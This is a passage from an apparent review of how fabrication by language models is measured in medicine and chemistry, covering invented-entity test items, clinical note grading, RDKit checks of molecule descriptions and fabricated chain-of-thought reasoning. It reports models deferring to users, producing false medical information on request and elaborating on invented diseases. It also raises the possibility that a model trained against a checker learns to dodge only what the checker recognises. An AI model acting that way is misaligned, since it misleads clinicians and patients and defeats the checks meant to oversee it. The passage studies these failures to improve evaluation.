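For four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues audited only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. An audit like this can't find cases where the model and the answer key give the same wrong answer, so its corrections will nearly always raise the score. These cases matter most in a test of fabrication, because an invented melting point that happens to match a misprint in the key counts as correct. Evaluators should therefore recheck a random sample of the answers that passed as well as those that failed.

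### Whether an inference is a fabrication

Clinical notes are harder to check because the source is a conversation, and a good doctor writes down more than the patient's words. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), researchers at the medical-software company Augnito, argue that graders should not count a clinician's legitimate inferences as hallucinations. They had an unnamed language model write notes from 100 anonymised consultations. The notes followed the SOAP format, which covers what the patient reports, what the doctor finds, the assessment and the plan.

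Two versions of a model judge then checked every claim against the transcript. The strict judge marked a claim as hallucinated if nobody had stated it in the conversation. The lenient judge accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw. It could also look up terms in medical references, but it had to reject any drug, dose or test with no basis in the conversation. The strict judge put the average hallucination rate at 35.2%, the lenient judge at 9.1% and human annotators at 10.4%.

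Some of the extra errors the strict judge flagged were about vocabulary, not inference. It flagged "emesis" because the transcript used "vomiting", and lisinopril because the patient had called the drug by its brand name, Zestril. In the paper's main example, the lenient judge reversed ten of the strict judge's verdicts, five of which were about vocabulary. People who want notes to stick to the source can still accept those five reversals.

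The lenient judge's agreement with the humans is also weaker evidence than it seems. Their averages can match even if the judge and the annotators object to different claims, and the paper credits only one doctor with checking the notes. As evidence that the lenient judge still catches fabrications, Vachhani and colleagues list two claims that both judges rejected, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither claim appears in the sample note they print.

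The case for strict grounding is that other people will use the note as a record of what happened. A doctor who reads it a year later can't tell which parts her colleague observed and which parts the software supplied. The sample note contains several details that the software supplied. For example, the patient says that he smoked for about fifteen years. The note records this as a "15 pack-year history", meaning the equivalent of a pack a day for fifteen years, but nobody asked how much he smoked. At two packs a day, the figure would be 30. In the United States, 20 pack-years is a common threshold for lung cancer screening, so the wrong number could mean he isn't offered a scan.

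The note also describes him as "in no acute distress". The lenient judge's instructions allow this phrase if the patient's vital signs are normal. The transcript contains no vital signs, but the judge accepted the phrase anyway. It also accepted the note's plan to consider referring him to a gastroenterologist, on the grounds that guidelines recommend this if symptoms persist. That may be good advice, but the doctor never mentioned it, so the note misstates her plan.

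The argument for allowing inference is most convincing for diagnoses. The patient had taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months, he had pain after meals, and the doctor ordered a test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers. Any clinician would suspect an ulcer. But the paper's example of an acceptable inference is "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease), while the sample note lists "Peptic ulcer disease" with no qualifier before any results are back. Norman and colleagues use a definition of hallucination that covers only statements "presented without qualifying language". Under that definition, "likely peptic ulcer" is acceptable, and the bare diagnosis is a hallucination until someone has verified it.

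A strict judge also needs all the input the model had. The sample note gives the patient's age as 54, which nobody mentions in the conversation. The age may have come from his chart, which the doctor refers to twice. If so, a judge with only the transcript would wrongly report it as fabricated.

A workable compromise is to label each claim as stated in the source, inferred from it, or unsupported. Evaluators can then report inferences and unsupported claims separately, and readers who need a strict record can add the two. Measurements and examination findings should never be labeled "inferred", because clinical reasoning cannot establish a blood pressure that nobody measured.

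## Asking about compounds, tests and diseases that do not exist

The simplest way to avoid a faulty answer key is to ask about something that does not exist. If a tester invents a blood test and a model explains what a high result means, the tester can call the explanation a fabrication without consulting a textbook or an expert panel. A question that names something the tester made up is a non-existent-entity item. The grader only has to check whether the model described the thing as real, so most of the effort goes into writing the questions. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) used 45 such items in a test of orthodontic advice.

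### Building the items

An invented name has to be plausible enough that a model might take it for real. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), a study of altered medical evidence, prompted a model for nonsense words that sound like real ones, and gave "wug" and "blicket" as examples. Psychologists have used both words with children for decades, so a model may well recognise them as nonsense. Names from fiction have a similar problem, because a model may correctly say that a drug comes from a novel, which is not fabrication. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) includes drugs and diseases from sources such as a list of fictional medicines, but separates them from newly coined names because many of them probably appear in models' training data.

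A tester who invents a name must check that nobody already uses it. This means searching chemical databases, patents and suppliers' catalogues for a compound, and the medical literature for a disease or test. Finding nothing is better evidence here than it was for the aspirin stabiliser, because the tester made up the name and only has to rule out a coincidence.

An invented name sometimes matches something real by coincidence. According to HealthDay, the best-known medical study of this kind included a fictitious laboratory test called "serum neurostatin". The test does not exist, but neurostatin is a real glycolipid from the brain that slows the growth of certain tumour cells in the laboratory. A grader who assumed that every description was invented would mark a model wrong for correctly mentioning this.

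The wording of the task also matters. The question "What is the cardiac spiral sign?" makes it easy for a model to say that it doesn't know, but a case history that lists the same invented sign between the patient's blood pressure and his ECG implies that the sign is real. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 21 models on more than 60,000 invented terms derived from real concepts in many fields. Even the most advanced models failed to abstain, especially when the question presumed that the thing existed, and average hallucination rates reached 86.7% in some cases.

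Testers also have to decide beforehand what counts as accepting the invention. The same response can deserve different marks depending on whether the name is invented or belongs to something real but rare:

| Model's response | Invented name | Real but rare name |
|---|---|---|
| Explains it in detail | Fabrication | Correct, if the details are right |
| Repeats it without comment | Passes on the error but adds nothing | No error |
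| Says it does not recognise it | Correct | Honest abstention |
| Says it does not exist | Correct | False |
| Asks whether the user meant something else | Often the best answer | Unhelpful but mostly harmless |

The second row is the hardest to score. A model that copies "cardiac spiral sign" into a summary has summarised faithfully, but someone who reads the summary may think the sign is real. It makes sense to report these cases separately from cases where the model explains what the sign means.

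Testers should run each item several times. If a model accepts half of the invented names in a single run, it may accept the same names every time, or it may accept any given name about half the time. A developer could fix the first problem by looking at the names it accepted, but not the second. Small sets also miss rare failures. If a model rejects all 50 names in a set, its true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 6%.

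### Why real but rare things belong in the test

Suppose a chemist tests two models on 100 invented compounds and 100 real but rare ones. Model A rejects 95 of the invented compounds but also 30 of the real ones. Model B rejects 85 of the invented compounds and 5 of the real ones.

Model B seems better at telling real compounds from invented ones, even though it accepts 15% of the invented compounds and Model A accepts only 5%. Model A's lower rate comes partly from a general tendency to reject unfamiliar names, not from knowing which compounds exist. A better measure is the gap between how often a model rejects invented compounds and how often it rejects real ones, which is 65 percentage points for Model A and 80 for Model B.

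The suspicion becomes expensive in ordinary use, where most names are real. Suppose the chemist asks 1,000 questions about rare compounds and gets 20 of the names wrong, so that they refer to nothing:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent compounds rejected | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Real compounds rejected | 294 of 980 | 49 of 980 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 6% | 26% |

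Model A catches two more errors and raises 245 more false alarms. After a week of this, she would probably stop reading its warnings.

When a model rejects a real compound, the harm depends on how its answer is worded. A researcher who reads "No such compound exists" might abandon a good idea because of a false statement, whereas "I have no information on this" is honest and leads her to check a database.

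In *Medical False Statements*, a 2026 study of false medical advice, Dennstädt reports that the medical model MediPhi accepted 0% of the false statements, but only because it refused almost every request. Ranking the models by acceptance alone would have put MediPhi first.

The real compounds must be about as obscure as the invented ones, with names of similar length and style. If the real compounds are all as famous as aspirin, a model can pass by rejecting anything unfamiliar. Graders should also check the details that models give about the real compounds, because results on HalluHard's short questions suggest that a model that rejects every invented compound may still make up a melting point for a real one.

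### Invented findings in patient cases

The best-known study of this kind is *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, by Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025). They created 300 simulated patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. Physicians validated the cases, which came in short and long versions with the same medical content. The team tested six models on them under three conditions: default settings, a prompt meant to reduce hallucinations, and a temperature of 0, which makes a model pick the most likely word at each step rather than choosing partly by chance.

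A response counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail. For example, one response described "Helkand Disease" as a rare genetic disorder that causes malabsorption and diarrhoea.

The models did this in 50% to 82% of cases. That range must exclude the runs with the special prompt, which lowered the average across all models from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best model, from 53% to 23%. Short cases produced slightly more hallucinations than long ones. Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference, which suggests that random sampling did not cause most of the fabrications. When a prompt mentioned an invented disease, an explanation of it was usually the most likely continuation.

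The prompt was a one-line caution that the information supplied might be inaccurate. In *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the team's hospital system, senior author Eyal Klang says the prompt cut errors "nearly in half". The average error rate fell by less than that, by a third, while GPT-4o's fell by more than half.

The study also collected too few responses to show whether a particular model always accepts a particular invention. Three hundred cases, six models and three conditions make 5,400 combinations, and the team collected 5,400 responses, so it can't have run every combination more than once. The averages are still fairly precise, because with 300 cases, chance alone would move a rate of 53% by about six percentage points either way.

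Later in 2025, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With a warning prompt, its rate fell to 7.67%, which matches 23 out of 300, so the number of cases was probably the same as in the earlier test. If "adopted or elaborated" is a broader criterion than the "elaborated" used for GPT-4o, the true gap between the two models is smaller.

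GPT-5 was therefore worse than GPT-4o without a warning and much better with one. It more likely deferred to the user in most cases than failed to recognise the inventions, since a warning shouldn't have helped this much if it couldn't recognise them. Models also defer to users about drugs they know well. *When helpfulness backfires* tested five models that could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly. It then asked them for false medical information that made sense only if a drug's brand and generic names belonged to different drugs. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied all 50 times, and Llama 3 70B, the most resistant model, refused only 21 times.

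However, the warning may also have made GPT-5 more likely to question any finding, including real ones. A rate of 7.67% on invented findings would be much less impressive if the same prompt led the model to question a third of real but rare ones. A hospital that adopts such a prompt should also test it on real findings.

Published results from this test seem to stop at GPT-5, which is now more than a year old. The nearest recent evidence comes from another Mount Sinai-led study, published in September 2026, which tested safety reminders on 20 models. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that potentially harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1% and that 19 of the 20 models improved. The models were given prepared clinical instructions rather than invented terms, so the result supports using reminders but doesn't show how often newer models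 treat Helkand Disease as real.

### False advice in discharge notes

In February 2026, the same group published a larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Doctors took real hospital discharge notes and inserted one false recommendation into each, such as telling patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The team also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short scenarios written by physicians. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* reproduces a *Lancet* summary with figures of 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. But the group's own press release, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives nine models and more than a million prompts.

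The study measures how well models resist false statements, which is related to fabrication but separate from it. Cold milk exists, so these items do not ask about a non-existent entity. A doctor has to know that the advice is wrong, and a model that accepts it repeats someone else's error without inventing anything.

The models accepted the false content about 32% of the time overall, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Dennstädt reports acceptance rates of 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for Reddit posts. The worst model accepted 63.6% of the false content, and GPT-4o accepted 10.6%. Models with specialized medical training did consistently worse than general ones.

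Klang concluded that the way a claim is written influences these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between discharge notes and Reddit posts is weak evidence for this, because the two also contained different false claims. Many of the Reddit myths were presumably well known, and the models may have been trained on corrections of them. Prompts that changed only the framing of a claim are better evidence. Acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points on average when a prompt added that many people supported the statement, and rose when it added that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed it.

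GPT-4o's results also varied greatly with the task. It elaborated on 53% of the invented findings in 2025 but accepted only 10.6% of the false statements in 2026. The two studies used different items and different instructions. In the 2026 study, the models had to detect misinformation, while the default prompt for the patient cases didn't suggest that anything was wrong. Most doctors who ask for a summary of a note don't also ask whether it is true, so the 53% figure is probably closer to ordinary use.

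### Invented microbes and invented compounds

Bacteria are convenient for this kind of test because their names follow strict rules and public registries list them. Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, a project at Germany's Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research, invented 200 names and checked that none appeared in the recognised databases. The names form four sets of 50:

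| Recipe | Example |
|---|---|
| Two English words | Blue Apple |
| Two Latin words | *Corpus magnum* |
| Real genus, invented species | *Escherichia phantasmus* |
| Invented genus, real species | *Pseudobacterium coli* |

In the microbe test, 57 models rated their knowledge of each invented microbe as limited, intermediate or extensive. Two of the three prompts also allowed "NA" for no knowledge. The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of responses, and the worst in about 65%. If "limited" also counts as a false claim, the range is roughly 0.5% to 92%. *Comparative Assessment of Large Language Models for Microbial Phenotype Annotation* (2025), a related paper, covers more than 50 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and the GPT-5 family, so the microbe test probably dates from around the same time.

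These results look far better than those from the patient cases, but the task was much easier. The models had to rate their knowledge, usually with an option for "nothing". They did not have to describe *Escherichia phantasmus*, so the test measures claimed knowledge, not fabricated traits. A model that rates its knowledge as "limited" might still invent a growth temperature if a microbiologist asked for one.

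The scoring can also favor a model that ignores instructions. A refusal or an "NA" scores three points, "limited" two, "intermediate" one and "extensive" none. The first prompt doesn't offer "NA" as an option, so a model that follows the instructions can score at most two points there. Even with perfect answers to the other two prompts, it averages 2.67, while a model that ignores the instructions and refuses can average 3.

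Münch and colleagues also tested thousands of real species and compared the models' ratings with the number of Google results for each name. This comparison helps detect a model that treats every name as suspect, since a response denying knowledge of *E. coli* would stand out. But it can't establish whether any of the models' information about the real species is true.

The best-known tests come from medicine and microbiology. Chemistry seems to have fewer, perhaps because nonexistent compounds are harder to invent. A systematic chemical name spells out the structure, so any name that follows the rules describes a molecule that might exist, even if nobody has made it. A model can correctly work out the molecule's formula and molecular mass from the name, so the tester must ask for something that requires a real sample or paper, such as a reported melting point. The right answer is that no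 report is known. A number the model clearly labels as an estimate should not count as a fabrication.

Invented drug names also make it hard to separate inference from fabrication. The ending "-olol" usually marks a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, so a model can reasonably answer that an unfamiliar name with that ending sounds like one, but any dose it adds is a fabrication.

### Bixonimania

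In 2024, researchers in Gothenburg, Sweden, invented an eye disease called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would treat it as real. Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026), which draws on a report in *Nature*, traces the disease's first appearance to two Medium blog posts on 15 March 2024. Two preprints followed on 26 April and 6 May.

The team planted many clues that the papers were fake. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates to "lying loser". His listed employer was Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, neither of which exists, and one paper included thanks to a professor at the Starfleet Academy.

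Within months, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity were presenting the disease as real, according to the newsletter aicentral. Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* describes how three researchers at an Indian medical institute then cited the preprints as legitimate sources in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal retracted their paper on 30 March 2026. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who led the experiment, told an interviewer that she had not expected preprints to have so much influence.

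The chatbots' answers about bixonimania, an invented disease, were false, but they may not have been hallucinations as HalluLens defines them. A model that repeats its training data isn't hallucinating under that definition, and after April 2024 that data could include two preprints on bixonimania. An answer that added something not in the preprints, such as a treatment, would still be a hallucination.

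An invented name stops working as a test of fabrication once people write about it. A model that described bixonimania in February 2024 would have been making it up, but by that summer it could have been summarising a preprint. A model can now correctly identify the disease as a hoax from news coverage, without being any better at recognising the next invented disease. The same is happening to the invented items in the patient cases. HealthDay printed "cardiac spiral sign" and "serum neurostatin" as examples of fakes, along with a chatbot's description of Helkand Disease, and future models may train on that article.

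Med-HALT, a medical benchmark from 2023, has had even longer to leak into training data. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists a "Fake Questions Test" among its parts, alongside questions whose right answer is "none of the above". *SAGE* (2026), which presents a method for generating medical training data, still uses the fake questions and reports a lower hallucination rate on them than the methods it was compared with. If all the models in such a comparison start from the same model, any leak should affect them equally and the ranking can still be fair. The rates themselves are weaker evidence of how a model would handle a fake question it has never seen.

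New items take little effort to write but more to check. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual health benchmark, instructed a language model to write fabricated questions that were "extremely stealthy and medically plausible". A model given that task will sometimes describe something real by accident, so someone still has to search for each invented term. Jung and Gonen have released both their terms and their method for generating them, so testers can make a private set, although sending an item to a company's chatbot discloses it to that company. Testers should also repeat the searches shortly before every run.

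### Whether anyone asks about things that do not exist

These tests are often criticized as artificial, since few doctors or chemists ask about diseases and compounds invented to mislead a model. This is a good reason not to treat the acceptance rate as the share of medical answers that contain fabrications. If one question in 200 contained a non-existent name and a model accepted 65% of them, only about three answers in 1,000 would contain a fabrication of this kind. Nobody seems to know the real proportion of such questions.

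Nonexistent names also arise by accident. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure, while hydroxyzine is an antihistamine. A nurse who types "hydralyzine" has named a drug that doesn't exist, and a model that silently picks one of the two may pick the wrong one. People misremember the names of tests, and speech-to-text software creates new ones, such as the "Hyperactivated Antibiotics" in the transcript that Kim and colleagues reproduce. In *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, several models also made up drug names when they answered obscure questions from China's licensing exam for pharmacists. If a doctor pasted such an answer into a patient's record, the next model to summarise that record would face the same situation as the models in Omar and colleagues' study. HLTH (2026) similarly argues that a model may amplify errors from human notes or earlier AI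 output instead of catching them.

This only partly answers the objection. Omar says that false details mislead chatbots "whether those errors are intentional or accidental", but all the errors in the patient cases were intentional. Accidental errors are often close to a real name and call for a different response. If a nurse types "hydralyzine", a reply that no such drug exists is correct, but a question about whether the nurse meant hydralazine or hydroxyzine is more useful. A hospital could mix misspelled and garbled names from its records with invented ones, then count separately how often a model's replies are requests for clarification, guesses or descriptions of nonexistent drugs.

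## Checking claims about molecules by computation

Invented names work as test items because the tester knows the truth beforehand. For real molecules, the structure can provide the correct answer. If a model writes that a molecule contains a carboxylic acid, software can check the statement against the structure in a fraction of a second. Chemists can therefore check thousands of statements without paying an expert to read them, and few other fields have a comparable method.

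### How the software works

Acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, has the SMILES CC(=O)O. Suppose a model describes it as a carboxylic acid with a methyl group and a ketone. A checker would take four steps:

1. It parses the SMILES. RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit, turns the text into a graph of two carbons and two oxygens, with a double bond between the second carbon and one of the oxygens. It works out the hydrogens from the usual bonding rules.
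2. It extracts the claims from the description. There are three here.
3. It looks for each group in the graph, using a pattern that specifies the atoms and bonds.
4. It labels each claim as supported or fabricated.

| Claim | What the pattern requires | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Carboxylic acid | A carbon with a double bond to one oxygen and a single bond to another that carries a hydrogen | Supported |
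| Methyl group | A carbon with three hydrogens | Supported |
| Ketone | A carbon with a double bond to oxygen and single bonds to two other carbons | Fabricated |

The third claim counts as fabrication rather than an ordinary mistake, even though ketones exist. The structure is the source the model had to describe, and nothing in it supports a ketone.

The patterns have to be written carefully. A pattern for alcohols that required only an oxygen bonded to a hydrogen would also match acetic acid, which isn't an alcohol.

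In *Trustworthy Molecular AI*, Cook and Masala (2026) applied these steps to descriptions of 451 antibacterial and antimicrobial compounds. Three small models wrote the descriptions: MolT5, which specialises in translating between molecules and text; Llama 3.1 8B; and TxGemma, a model for drug development. The checker had patterns for 21 functional groups and also examined rings and numerical properties.

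MolT5 misclassified acetic acid, one of the compounds, as a ketone. Llama's text called it "A simple molecule!" and identified it as formaldehyde, yet received a perfect score for grammar. TxGemma identified it correctly. The study shows that fluent text can be wrong, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens because Cook and Masala give no overall rate of invented groups.

Their checker also allows up to three changed letters when it matches the names of groups, to account for variations in terminology. But "ester" and "ether" differ by only two letters, and "amine" and "amide" by one, so the checker could accept a claim that a molecule contains an ether when it has an ester but no ether.

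The study does report values for LogP, a measure of how strongly a compound prefers an oily solvent to water. TxGemma's values differed from RDKit's by 2.56 on average, which is a factor of more than 300 because the scale is logarithmic. RDKit estimates LogP from a compound's structure and doesn't measure it, so a small difference would mean little, but this one is large.

A more demanding check is to rebuild the exact molecule from its description. This also catches omissions, because a description that doesn't specify where a group attaches may fit several molecules. Cai, He and colleagues (2026), in *MolLangData*, had experts and language models rebuild molecules from 2,000 descriptions that a model had written using detailed structural data. They found 98.6% of the descriptions were precise. The method is hard to automate cheaply, because a model that fails to rebuild a molecule may have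 misread a good description.

### Correct answers with invented reasons

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chemist might read it to decide whether to trust the answer. Li, Ren and colleagues tested whether the reasoning is reliable enough for this use in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (July 2026).

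The experiments used four open reasoning models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. Three were chemistry models (Chem-R, ChemDFM-R and ether-0), and the fourth was a small general model from DeepSeek. The twelve task variants included producing a molecule from a description, describing a molecule, and working out which starting materials would give a given product.

A rule-based program found the functional groups mentioned in each chain of thought. It labelled a group as fabricated only if the group was missing from the question, the model's answer and, where there was one, the reference answer. This rule is lenient because if a model wrongly put an ester in its answer and mentioned the ester in its reasoning, the claim counted as supported.

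Even so, 35% of Chem-R's chains of thought contained at least one fabricated group when the task was to produce a molecule from a description. In one example, the model brought nitrogen atoms into its reasoning and then gave exactly the right molecule, which contains no nitrogen. The 3,300 responses to this task divide as follows (the second row comes from subtraction):

| | No fabricated group | At least one fabricated group |
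|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct answer | 28% | 13% |
| Any other answer | 37% | 22% |

Li and colleagues report that about 31% of exactly correct answers had a fabricated group. The table implies about 37% for the other answers. The correlation between the fabrication score and correctness was below 0.02, so a correct answer is almost no evidence of sound reasoning, and a benchmark that grades only answers would miss the fabrication.

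Semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty, didn't reveal hallucination either. It measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly, here ten times. The models' averages ranged only from about 1.07 to 1.37, while their hallucination scores varied several-fold. This comparison used one average per model, so semantic entropy might still help to flag individual responses. But on most of the tasks it measured disagreement between final answers, and a model can reach the same answer ten times while inventing different things along the way.

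To find out how a correct answer can follow from false reasons, the team took responses with correct answers, replaced the functional groups named in the reasoning with wrong ones, and had the model answer again from the altered reasoning. This made 1–11% of the answers wrong, depending on the model and task, compared with 16–78% when the same kind of change was made to the question. On the 669 translation and retrosynthesis questions that Chem-R was tested on both ways, changing the reasoning made 34 answers wrong and changing the question made 276 wrong.

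So the models relied heavily on the question and very little on their own remarks about functional groups. Other parts of the reasoning mattered more. When the team gave Chem-R the chain of thought for a different molecule, about 30% of its correct answers became wrong. Chem-R often drafts pieces of SMILES as it works, and where it had, corrupting the draft spoiled 11.4% of answers, compared with 5.7% for corrupting the names of functional groups.

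Li and colleagues therefore describe the chain of thought as a scratchpad. This is awkward for reviewers, because the sentences that are easiest to read and check affect the answer least. The study did not test whether chemists make worse decisions after reading fabricated reasoning.

### Training a model to invent less

The team also measured the share of claimed groups that were fabricated at four stages in the training of one line of models:

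| Stage | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before chemistry training | 34.7% |
| After training on chemistry examples with written reasoning | 22.1% |
| After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers (Chem-R) | 22.6% |
| After further reinforcement learning that also checked the reasoning | 4.3% |

Rewarding correct answers did not reduce fabrication, presumably because a correct answer earned the same reward whether the reasons were true or false. In the last stage, the model earned the accuracy reward only if its reasoning contained no fabricated group. Its task scores did not fall.

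The 4.3% may make the model look better than it is, because the same program supplied both the reward and the final measurement. The model may have learned to avoid claims that the program recognises, rather than false claims in general. It also wrote its complete answer inside its reasoning in 22% of responses, up from 14%. Li and colleagues suggest this could be a shortcut, where the model picks a structure early and then describes it. They trained the final model only once, so they call the result a proof of concept.

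One of the team's chemists checked 257 of the claims the program had extracted and confirmed 249 (96.9%), but nobody estimated how many claims it missed. The program mainly covers functional groups, so it would usually not score a false statement about how a reaction proceeds.

The results also come from fairly weak models. In *MolecularIQ*, Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026) tested 38 open models on questions that software can answer exactly from a molecule's structure, such as how many rings it has. Among the chemistry models, ChemDFM-R did best, with 8.7% correct, and ether-0 scored 6.5%. The best general model, GPT-OSS 120B, scored 47.5%.

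Closed models can do much better on some tasks. *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (Runcie, Imrie and Deane, 2026) gave GPT-5 the SMILES of molecules with two halogen atoms and asked how many bonds lay between them. GPT-5 was right 92.2% of the time, even on a low reasoning setting, but only 43.5% of the time when converting SMILES into a systematic chemical name. Models that read structures this well probably invent fewer functional groups, but there seem to be no published results from the chain-of-thought test on GPT-5 or its successors.

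### Comparing a description with a reference text

Descriptions of molecules also cover uses, natural sources and biological effects, which no pattern can find in a structure. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *How to Detect and Defeat Molecular Mirage*, a separate team, proposed a score called Mol-Hallu that compares a model's answer with reference text instead. It uses a list of 97,219 chemical terms to separate the scientific terms in an answer from the ordinary words. A term earns full credit if it is in the reference answer and can earn some if it is in a longer description of the molecule. The score is then:

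Mol-Hallu = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

P = γ × P(words) + (1 − γ) × P(terms)

γ = 1 − √(wrong terms ÷ all terms)

R is recall, the share of the reference answer that the model reproduced. P is precision, the share of the model's answer that matches the references, calculated separately for ordinary words and scientific terms. A higher score means less hallucination.

As printed, the formula can give an answer a higher score when the model adds an invented term. Suppose an answer has three correct terms and no wrong ones, P(words) is 0.5 and R is 0.6. Then γ is 1, the terms have no effect on P, and the score is 0.55. If the model adds one invented term, γ falls to 0.5 and P(terms) is 0.75 (ignoring an averaging step over phrases of different lengths). P rises to 0.625 and the score to 0.61. In the paper's demonstration, scores fell steeply as errors accumulated, so this may be rare in practice, or the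 software may differ from the printed formula.

The best score in the paper was 62.2, for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o scored 55.7, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored only 46.7. R1's wording also overlapped less with the references, so style may account for some of its deficit. Reference texts are also incomplete. If neither text mentioned acetic acid's methyl group, Mol-Hallu would count a true statement about it as wrong, while RDKit would confirm it.

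The paper's most useful finding for people who write tests is that the models' accuracy fell by about 21% when the team replaced the drug name in a question with "this molecule" or a misleading name. Accuracy fell by only about 5% when they removed the SMILES instead. The models were mostly recalling facts about a familiar name, so a test of whether they can read structures should leave the names out.

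*Entropy-Guided Dynamic Tokens for Graph-LLM Alignment in Molecular Understanding* (2026) combined the two approaches. It used GPT-5, RDKit and manual checks to list the functional groups in 200 molecules, then used GPT-5 to judge whether a model's description mentioned any groups not on the list.

### Whether models can find the errors themselves

If models could reliably find such errors, developers could have them check their own descriptions. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MolErr2Fix*, tested this with 525 molecules. They had several models describe the molecules, and chemists then marked 1,193 errors in the descriptions, explained each one and wrote a correction. The errors fall into six types, of which wrong functional groups are the most common, at 26.6%. The benchmark has four tasks:

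| Task | What the model has to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Name the types of error in the description | 66.6% (Grok-3) |
| Locate | Mark the wrong passage | 60.1% (GPT-4o, after seeing five examples) |
| Explain | Explain why a marked passage is wrong | 43.1% (o4-mini) |
| Correct | Rewrite the passage correctly | 12.5% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

The detection figure is an F1 score, which combines the share of real error types the model found with the share of its reports that were right. GPT-4o graded the explanations and corrections by comparing them with the chemists' versions.

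The first two results are less impressive than they look. The descriptions contain 2.27 errors on average, so a program that always reported all six error types would catch every error, and up to 38% of its reports would be right. Under the paper's definitions, that gives an F1 score of up to 55%, and only Grok-3 scored higher. A wrong passage counts as located if the model's marking overlaps it by at least half. Wrong passages average 420 characters and descriptions 652, so a model could often succeed by marking the whole description.

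Every description in the benchmark also contains an error, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model would object to a correct description. A test that uses only invented compounds is misleading for the same reason.

GPT-4o was especially bad at detecting wrong chain lengths and wrong positions on a ring, with F1 scores of 12.7% and 7.9%. Software can count atoms and positions without error, so it suits these checks better than a language model does. The models in the study are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

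### The claim that hallucinations help drug discovery

Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Hallucinations Help?*, argue that false descriptions of molecules can be useful. They asked seven models yes-or-no questions about molecules, such as whether a compound can enter the brain. Each prompt contained either the molecule's SMILES alone or the SMILES with a description. The descriptions came from language models, MolT5, or facts in PubChem, a public chemical database.

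The main result is that Falcon3-Mamba-7B had a ROC-AUC of 53.7% with GPT-4o's descriptions and 45.5% with the PubChem facts, a difference of 8.2 percentage points. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%. Reversing all of Falcon's answers in the PubChem condition would have given 54.5%. For the other six models, the PubChem facts gave a better average than any of the generated descriptions.

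It is also unclear how inaccurate the descriptions were. Yuan and colleagues compared them with MolT5's descriptions, and most models scored between 7% and 14% for consistency. But MolT5 is itself a language model, and it called acetic acid a ketone in Cook and Masala's work, so a description that disagrees with MolT5's may be correct.

The paper's strongest evidence that false content helps is that DeepSeek-R1 labelled 85% of the helpful descriptions as misdescribing the molecule's structure. That figure means little without the share among unhelpful descriptions, which might also be 85%. Some datasets were also small. The one on toxicity in clinical trials had 148 test molecules, of which only 11 were positive. A better experiment would give each molecule a description written for a different one. If scores still rose, the content of the descriptions could not be the reason.

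Even if the effect is real, the descriptions could still be false. Suppose a model wrongly labels every fatty molecule a steroid. Fatty molecules tend to enter the brain more easily, so the word "steroid" could help another model predict which molecules enter it. A chemist who read the same description would be misled about the molecule's structure.

### What the structure cannot settle

A SMILES string can pass the software's checks even if the molecule is unstable or nobody has ever made it. RDKit accepts both ethanol (CCO), which keeps for years in a bottle, and vinyl alcohol (C=CO), which normally rearranges into acetaldehyde. Judging a proposed synthesis route requires a chemist or an experiment.

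Properties are even harder to check. Bartmann and colleagues left solubility, biological activity and reaction outcomes out of their benchmark because no software can calculate them exactly from a molecule's structure. *Domain-Agnostic Molecular Generation with Chemical Feedback* (2023) uses the term "molecular hallucination" for molecules that are chemically valid, and so would pass a check of structure alone, but lack the properties the user wanted.

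A sentence can contain both kinds of claim. Cook and Masala give the example of a model that attributes broad-spectrum antibiotic activity to a compound's β-lactam ring. Software can find the ring, but only tests on bacteria can establish the activity. Penicillin G has a β-lactam ring but works against a fairly narrow range of bacteria. A checker should therefore separate the two claims, marking the ring as supported and the activity as unverified until someone finds the data.

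## Testing reaction conditions and laboratory procedures

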